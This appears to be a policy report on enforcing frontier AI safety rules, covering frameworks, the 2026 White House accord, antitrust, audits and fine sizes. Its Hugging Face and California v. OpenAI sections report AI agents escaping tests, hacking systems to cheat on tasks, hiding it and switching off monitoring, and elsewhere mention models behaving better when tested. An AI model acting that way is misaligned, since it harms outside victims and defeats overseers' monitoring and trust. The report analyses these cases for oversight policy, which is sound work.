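At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of sixteen companies, which overlapped with the first, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every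 best practice found among the twelve would have scored 52%.

Those scores measure how good the documents are, not whether the companies follow them. But weak documents also hinder enforcement, because nobody can catch a company breaking a limit it never set. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies generally failed to specify which model abilities would make them pause development.

The companies' limits also differ. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, pointed out that Meta's framework at the time required safeguards only when a model had every ability needed for a particular disaster, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. One lab could therefore hold back a model that another would have released, and each could say it had followed its own policy.

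Ayobami also describes a plainer lapse. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. It published one some weeks later. Google was criticised for the delay but not penalised, and Google DeepMind's own council reviewed how the lab applied its safety framework.

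### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their own safety requirements depend partly on what their rivals do. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Ayobami examined in April 2025, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or approached a dangerous level of ability without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

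The case for such a clause is that one company's restraint protects few people if a rival sells an equally dangerous model. An honest company might also prefer stating its exceptions in advance to breaking a promise later. Ayobami objects that the clause lets competing labs decide when to abandon safeguards.

Such a clause would also be a problem for an industry body. If one developer cuts corners, it goes unpunished, and every rival with the clause has a reason to do the same and can do so without breaking its own policy.

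According to Mark, Anthropic has since gone further and abandoned a safety guarantee that had applied to its new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark takes this as evidence that developers need a common rule. The explanation suggests that Anthropic would find it easier to keep a strict promise if its rivals had to keep the same one, but a company under commercial pressure would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

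### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, applies one set of promises to several rivals. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. So the head of a company that would have to obey the standard also led the work of writing it.

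*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. First, the company monitors its own models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and the outside auditor assesses the same controls. Both report to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes what they find.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

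All four layers report to the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A recent episode at OpenAI supports Khanna's point. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives might have dismissed a second internal team's warnings too.

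Developers do sometimes hold back voluntarily, though. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

The companies agreed the December deadlines for internal teams and outside auditors with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. A company could also meet the January deadline for minimum standards by setting itself easy ones. It will be much simpler to check whether each company has hired an auditor by 31 December.

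The accord sets no consequence for a company that hasn't kept its promises. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says existing laws would punish companies for neglecting security, but safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, The News International reports. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission normally pursues companies that deceive consumers, so it would be the natural federal agency to act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have kept its promises. It still has the power to do so, but Trump's omission gives the companies little reason to expect a case.

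The remaining sanction is the president's displeasure, which can hurt a company that wants government contracts or favourable policy. But this sanction depends on who is in favour at the time. Trump also has an interest in presenting the accord as a success, and publicly punishing a signatory would mean admitting that self-policing had failed in that case.

The accord could still become stronger. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. The Forum could in time collect audit results and compare members as INPO does, but it would still need an insurer, a large group of customers or a regulator to act on the comparison.

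### Companies that stay outside

An association cannot discipline a company that never joined. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch at which the other companies agreed the accord, but Stan reports that neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Nobody can therefore accuse either company of breaking it. Staying out does not make them lax, and Microsoft helped found the forum that now carries the signatories' messages. All six signatories are American, so the foreign developers that critics of regulation worry about have not signed it either.

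This gives the designers of a voluntary scheme an awkward choice. Severe penalties will keep away the companies most likely to incur them, but if penalties are mild, careless companies may join for the sake of appearances, as the dirtier chemical firms seem to have done. The designers can escape this choice only by making it worse for a company to stay out than to join, for instance by persuading large customers to buy only from members.

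### Competition law

Persuading customers or suppliers to avoid a rival can be illegal. American competition (antitrust) law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a group boycott can be one.

In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers tried to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. Members refused to supply any shop that stocked copies, and the guild employed inspectors, held hearings and fined members who did not comply. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC*, holding that the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying itself was wrong. If AI companies jointly cut off a careless rival, lawyers would probably cite this case against them.

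Courts have been more lenient towards expulsion from bodies that a company can do without. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a group of office-supply shops that bought goods together had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the group dominated the market or controlled something its competitors needed. An AI association therefore takes little legal risk when it expels a company that loses little by leaving. The risk grows if membership becomes essential for getting chips, insurance or customers, which is also when the threat of expulsion would deter members from ignoring the standard.

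Fair procedure reduces the risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two outside brokers and refused to explain why. The Court held the exchange liable, largely because it had given the brokers no chance to answer. An AI body would be safer if it published its criteria, let independent people decide cases, and heard from the accused company before any decision.

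A shared standard can also break the law by discouraging companies from exceeding it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Agreeing on minimum tests is much safer for AI developers than agreeing not to exceed them. Agreeing to delay new models would be riskier still, because rivals that jointly hold back products may be restricting supply, whatever their reasons.

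These rules pose less risk to brokers who discipline each other, because Congress wrote their private regulator into securities law and put a public agency above it. Congress could do the same for AI. Compulsory membership would also bring in the American developers that declined to join, and any foreign developer that needs the American market enough to accept the industry body's rules.

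## Writing enforceable duties and detecting breaches

Even a regulator with full power over a developer has to show that the developer broke a rule. How hard that is depends on how legislators wrote the rule and whether anyone discovers the breach.

### Three ways to write a duty

Legislators can tell a company to plan for a risk, tell it exactly what to do, or hold it responsible for the outcome. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out these options in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), drawing on rules for food safety, pollution and industrial accidents. They argued that planning duties suit industries in which companies differ a lot and officials cannot easily measure the outcome. Frontier AI has both features.

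The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly take this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and then follow it. To prove a breach, the attorney general compares what the company promised in its framework with what it did, and doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or hurt anyone.

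A lax developer can comply with SB 53 by promising very little, because the law lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company choose its own limits and safeguards. The company can also word a promise so loosely that its meaning is open to dispute later. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident" it had complied. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with a high level of hacking ability, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

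Planning duties can still change what companies do. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) examined fourteen American state laws that required factories to write plans for cutting their use or release of toxic chemicals. Most of the laws did not require the factories to carry out their plans. Among the roughly 31,000 plants in the study, releases fell further at those under the laws, mainly in the first six years. Some managers probably found savings they had never looked for. An AI developer may have fewer savings to find, because many of its precautions take money and time without saving any.

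A fixed requirement leaves less room for interpretation. Suppose a law required companies to test a model's hacking ability on machines with no route to the internet. To prove a breach, the regulator would only have to show that a route existed, which it could do from network records. The company's reasons and the quality of its other precautions wouldn't matter.

Under this approach, a company can pass the test but defeat its purpose. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming about 482,000 diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on one required test. It might even do so by accident, since some models can detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do.

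Fixed rules also go out of date. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions telling the models to behave. A legislator might reasonably want to ban relying on either alone, but a law that required human monitors would make testing less safe if AI monitors became much better than people, which may happen soon.

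The last option is a duty not to cause harm, or not to create an unreasonable risk of it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid such risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 1047's successor, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

A duty to avoid causing harm covers dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about, and a company cannot meet it by filing a document. But the state usually has to prove that harm occurred, that the developer caused it, and that a careful company would have acted differently. A lax developer can prepare for that argument by collecting consultants' reports and evidence that its rivals acted the same way. And if skipping a precaution leads to disaster one time in a thousand, 999 out of 1,000 developers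 that skip it will never face a claim. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit also fails when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

A law could combine the three by using a published framework for most risks, adding a few fixed requirements where officials know what they want and can check it, and keeping liability for harm in reserve. A duty to keep records is probably the most useful fixed requirement. If a developer must store its monitoring logs for two years and cannot produce them, it has broken the law whatever the logs would have shown. Without such a duty, a lax developer may keep no records, and the regulator would then have to prove what happened without them.

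### The Hugging Face intrusion and SB 53's threshold

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI said its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

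California has since given a more detailed account, which Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) summarises. According to the state, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) describes an independent investigation, which concluded that the agents hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them and then tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

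The state nonetheless took the view that the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
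- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion apparently injured nobody, and a break-in at one company falls far short of $1 billion of damage. The fourth category comes closest to applying, because the agents did try to hide their activity. But the state would have had to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to defeat its controls, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

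A later disclosure may fit the fourth category better. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Lawyers could still argue at length about whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

With a threshold based on injury, officials hear about a dangerous failure only after it has hurt someone. Legislators could instead require a report whenever a developer's model enters a computer system without the owner's permission. The EU's code of practice is closer to this: developers should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody died.

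If a leading developer loses control of its agents about 80 times, as in OpenAI's case, a small office could read 80 short reports and ask for more detail on the worst incidents. This makes the usual objection to a low threshold, that trivial reports will bury the serious ones, less worrying.

### California v. OpenAI

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the incident, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When he sued on 16 November, he alleged that OpenAI had responded to the subpoena with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and had refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

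The complaint does not bring a separate claim under SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. In the introduction, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies" but does not mention SB 53. Press reports list the same two claims.

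According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. That allegation resembles an SB 53 violation, but Bonta may have preferred the older law because judges have interpreted it for decades, and because it covers anything the company told the public, whereas an SB 53 framework is about catastrophic risks.

The state can still use a breach of SB 53 as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, at the lower penalty of $2,500 per violation. That law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that it makes a violation of any other law "independently actionable".

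For the deception part of that claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead people, but not that a customer believed them and lost money. Bonta says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it removed safeguards from the models it was testing and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped.

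Deception claims are easiest to bring against companies that promised a lot. Bonta would have had no false statement to quote against a rival that had said nothing about monitoring. SB 53 partly corrects this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, but a developer with a vague framework is still harder to bring a claim against than one with a strict framework.

The public nuisance claim works as a duty not to cause harm. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI could reply that its agents attacked particular organisations, not the public. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state has raised the possibility of rogue agents interfering with power grids and hospitals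 in future.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a Californian appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's courts seem more favourable to Bonta, but his case appears to be the first in which an American state has applied public nuisance law to AI agents in internal tests, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026).

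No court has yet found that OpenAI did anything wrong. The company has acknowledged the intrusion, but the claims that it knew its test environment was flawed, put growth before safety and obstructed the investigation are unproven. OpenAI had not filed a response on the day of the suit. Boone reports that the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the case "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have recognised. Pusateri also said that since the intrusion OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

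OpenAI does have a point about its rivals. Four days before Bonta sued, several nonprofits brought their own unfair competition case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, and cites news stories that attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models. Private plaintiffs face a harder task than Bonta because the Unfair Competition Law lets them sue only if they have lost money or property. Similar failures at other companies do not show that OpenAI took reasonable care. But if the state sues only OpenAI, the others may conclude that it was sued because it attracted attention.

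Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News reports that OpenAI's public log lists only 28 incidents, and that the victims included a law enforcement agency, schools and foreign government bodies. Some reports describe all 80 as undisclosed, which cannot be right if the log covers the same kind of event.

The gap of about 50 might mean that OpenAI hid most of its failures, or that it counted differently for different purposes, for example by leaving out escapes that touched nobody else's system. "Loss of control" has no agreed definition, and no law required OpenAI to keep a public log. A statute that defined the term and required developers to report every case would make the comparison meaningful.

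### How regulators can find breaches

The Hugging Face attack was discovered by its victim, not through any of SB 53's reporting duties. Many other breaches, such as a skipped safety test or poorly guarded model weights, have no victim to complain, so the authorities need other ways to find them.

#### Information requests

The simplest way to get information from a developer is to ask for it. In August 2026 fifteen American states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter relies on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the states. A subpoena is stronger, but if the company sends only public material such as blog posts, the attorney general has to ask a judge to order a fuller answer.

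Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it needs and set a deadline. Refusing to answer, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, is a violation, so the Office can seek a fine for a bad answer without first proving that the model was unsafe.

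The Office sent its first requests in August and September 2026, soon after its enforcement powers began. Published accounts disagree on the exact dates and on how many companies received one. A request doesn't imply wrongdoing, and asking developers what they are doing is a sensible first step for a regulator with new powers. But the Office still needs to know what to ask for, because a developer can answer every question truthfully without mentioning an incident the Office hasn't heard about.

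#### Regular reports

A duty to report at set times avoids that problem because the developer must report without being asked. Under SB 53, developers publish a transparency report whenever they release or substantially modify a frontier model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These assessments are more relevant to a case like Hugging Face, where the agents ran on experimental versions that the public could not use. By default, developers send a summary every three months, but they may propose another reasonable schedule. They also write the assessments themselves.

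#### Audits

An outside auditor can check such claims against the company's records. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The accuracy of an audit can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of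 the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

Auditors in Gujarat had a number to check, whereas an auditor of a frontier developer may only have the company's own framework. If that framework is vague, even a careful audit will find that the company complied with it. Mills reports that on the day of the Californian suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. They may well find problems that OpenAI missed, but the company set up the arrangement itself and could presumably end it.

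#### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a breach before any auditor does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the federal securities regulator did. The share was much higher in health care, where a whistleblower who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money the government recovers.

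SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers but does not pay them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law covers. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to see an agent leave its test environment may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but dangerous practices are often legal, as the Hugging Face case shows.

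The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. This helps a company that wants to know about its own failures. In the EU, staff can report directly to the regulator through a confidential tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025.

#### Testing the model

Finally, officials can examine the model themselves. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office do this if a company's documents leave it unsure about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An examination can expose false claims about what the model can do or how easily users can get round its safeguards.

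Testing a company's current model is a poor way to find out how the company behaved during development. A model that performs safely today may have repeatedly escaped from its test environment while it was being developed, and the version that escaped may no longer exist. To establish what happened, the regulator needs logs, witnesses or a confession.

### Making it pay to report

A developer that discovers its own breach can report it or hide it. Suppose the fine for hiding a breach is $100 million, and the authorities have a one in four chance of finding and penalising it. Hiding the breach then costs $25 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money will report it only if the penalty for a reported breach is below $25 million.

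Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the penalty for a reported breach is set just under the expected penalty for hiding it, at perhaps $24 million in this case, a company has almost as much reason as before to obey the rule. But the regulator learns about many more breaches, because companies that break the rule now come forward, and investigators can spend their time on those that don't report.

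Reporting a breach may also lead to private lawsuits and lost customers, losses the regulator cannot waive. If these would cost the developer $20 million whenever the breach becomes public, reporting costs the penalty plus $20 million. Hiding the breach carries a one-in-four chance of losing $120 million, or $30 million on average. The penalty for a reported breach must therefore be below $10 million for reporting to cost less. If the lawsuits and lost customers would cost more than about $33 million, the developer loses less on average by hiding the breach, even if the regulator waives the entire penalty for reporting it.

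OpenAI is in a similar position. It disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion and now faces a class action as well as California's suit. To encourage other developers to keep reporting incidents, legislators could bar private plaintiffs from using a company's incident report as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. Victims would keep all their rights, though suing would be somewhat less convenient. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, which keeps them from the press but does not give the company immunity.

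Better detection also helps, because a company has more reason to report promptly if an employee might go to the authorities first. If whistleblowers and audits raised the chance of discovery from one in four to one in two, hiding would cost $60 million on average in the example with lawsuits, and the regulator could charge a company up to $40 million after a report without deterring it from reporting.

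Kaplow and Shavell assume that companies know when they have broken a rule. OpenAI says it didn't know about the Hugging Face attack until the victim called. Jennifer Arlen warned in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that heavy penalties can discourage a company from investigating itself, because its findings may be used to punish it. A developer with poor monitoring could honestly report no breaches. The law therefore has to penalise poor monitoring separately, and more severely than a breach the developer reports itself.

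### A working scheme, and how leniency can become a licence

The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a scheme of this kind, its Audit Policy, since 1995. The agency divides a penalty into one part that reflects how serious the violation was and another that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid all of the first part, but normally still has to pay the second.

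Keeping the second part stops companies from treating a report as permission. Suppose a developer saves $15 million by not isolating its test environment. If the penalty for a reported breach is $5 million, the developer can report itself and still keep $10 million. If the penalty is $20 million, it loses $5 million. In the simple example without lawsuits, the penalty for a reported breach must therefore be between $15 million and $25 million. If the developer stood to gain $40 million, no discount could both deter the breach and encourage a report, so the regulator would need a larger fine for hiding the breach or a better chance of detecting it.

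The agency also refuses leniency for violations that caused serious actual harm and for repeats of the same violation at the same site within three years. The company must come forward before an inspector or whistleblower would have exposed the violation. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or singled them out for closer attention. Leniency therefore seems to work best on companies that already expect an inspection.

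When officials apply such conditions carelessly, unsafe conduct can continue, as it did in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration lets airlines avoid a civil penalty if they disclose an accidental violation and stop it immediately. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It then flew them on more than 1,400 further flights, but a supervisor at the agency accepted the disclosure anyway. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in six.

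The public learned about this because two of the agency's inspectors told Congress. The agency then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The rules already required the airline to stop, but the supervisor had become too friendly with the company to enforce them. A leniency scheme for AI should therefore have a second official or a court confirm that the developer fixed the problem.

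An AI scheme would also need a different rule for repeated breaches from the Environmental Protection Agency's. If a developer lost control of its agents 80 times, the agency's approach would forgive the first incident and might refuse leniency for the rest, which would give the developer a strong reason to hide the second. A better rule would raise the penalty with each reported incident but keep it below what the developer could expect to pay for staying silent.

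## How large a fine must be to deter

A company that breaks a safety rule stands to save money but risks a penalty if it is caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed this gamble in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In its simplest form, his rule is that a fine deters a breach when the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught exceeds the gain from the breach.

Lab B, the careless company in the earlier comparison of three labs, gains $500 million a year by skipping its safety programme. If the authorities have a one in four chance of catching and penalising it, the fine must exceed $2 billion for each year of the breach to deter it. That threshold would fall to $500 million if they were certain to catch it, and rise to $5 billion if the chance were one in ten.

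The one-in-four chance of detection is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American companies normally come to light. The estimate is based on what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its clients had to hire new auditors, who examined the books more closely. A skipped safety test may be harder to discover than fraud because there is no victim to complain.

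Delay makes the required fine larger. If B would pay four years after the breach and discounts future money at 10% a year, a $2 billion fine is equivalent to paying about $1.4 billion at the time of the breach. The fine would have to exceed $2.9 billion to have the same effect as an immediate $2 billion fine.

Becker's rule also assumes that the company knows its odds of being fined and cares only about the average result. A cautious board might comply to avoid even a small chance of losing $1.5 billion, but a much larger fine might not deter an overconfident board.

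### Gain to the company or harm to others

Legislators can base a fine on what the company gained or on the harm its breach was likely to do. A gain-based fine is meant to stop the breach altogether. A harm-based fine makes the company pay, on average, for the damage it risks, but the company can still go ahead if the breach is worth it. Becker preferred to base fines on harm, because a breach that brings more benefit than harm leaves society better off.

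Suppose skipping the safety programme creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs other people $300 billion. The expected harm is $300 million a year. With a one in four chance of detection, the harm-based fine is $1.2 billion. B would pay $300 million a year on average and still gain $200 million, so it would continue to skip the programme.

That might be acceptable if B's whole $500 million were a benefit to society, but only $200 million of it is saved on safety work. The other $300 million comes from launching earlier, and much of that is probably revenue that Lab A would otherwise have earned. Apart from what customers gain from an earlier launch, society saves $200 million and risks $300 million, so it would be better off if B obeyed the rule.

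A harm-based fine also requires an estimate of how likely an AI disaster is, and experts disagree enormously about that. Officials can use a company's accounts to estimate much of what it gained from a violation. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a computer model called BEN to calculate what a polluter saved by avoiding or postponing compliance. Estimating what a developer earned by launching two months early would be harder, but easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

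Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that officials should charge companies for harm when they can measure the harm well, and punish breaches of a standard when they are surer of how companies ought to behave than of the harm. Frontier AI looks like a case for punishment, because few people doubt that a developer should test a model, even though nobody can say how much harm an untested one will do to the public.

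### What current and proposed laws allow

The American state laws set their maximum fines as fixed sums. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, and the actual amount depends on the severity of the violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*. The law is meant to prevent disasters that could do more than $1 billion of damage, so the maximum fine is at most a thousandth of that damage.

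New York has since amended its RAISE Act, cutting the penalties that Frazier criticised from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois chose the same two figures for its SB 315 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models rises with their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year (European Commission, *Article 101*). California's Unfair Competition Law has by far the smallest maximum, at $2,500 per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*).

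US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the bill's maximum penalty as $250,000 "per violation, per day" in one place and only "per day" in another. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

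The table applies each maximum to Lab B, which has $10 billion of turnover. It assumes that B breaks one rule for a year, that a court treats this as a single, first violation, and that B has a one-in-four chance of paying.

| Law | Maximum | Status in December 2026 | Most B could pay | Expected fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force | $1 million | $250,000 | Counsel Stack |
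| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 | $1 million | $250,000 | Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 | $1 million | $250,000 | Latham & Watkins |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 | $300 million | $75 million | European Commission |
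| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | In force | $2,500 | $625 | Counsel Stack |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day, as reported | Not passed | $91 million | $23 million | Mills |

None of these would deter B, which needs to expect a loss of more than $500 million. Even if detection were certain, the EU's maximum fine would cost B $300 million, which is less than it gains. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a fine of 3% of turnover would outweigh a $500 million gain only for a company with turnover above about $67 billion.

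B might also pay less than the EU maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and that developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

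Turnover is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is when the developer gives it away. A company that has spent billions on training but earns almost nothing can be fined at most €15 million, however many people download the model.

Legislators could instead tie the maximum fine to the gain. American federal criminal law already allows a court to fine an offender up to twice what it gained or twice what its victims lost. For B that would be $1 billion, or $250 million in expectation, which is half of what deterrence requires. A fine of twice the gain is enough only if the authorities catch more than half of all breaches.

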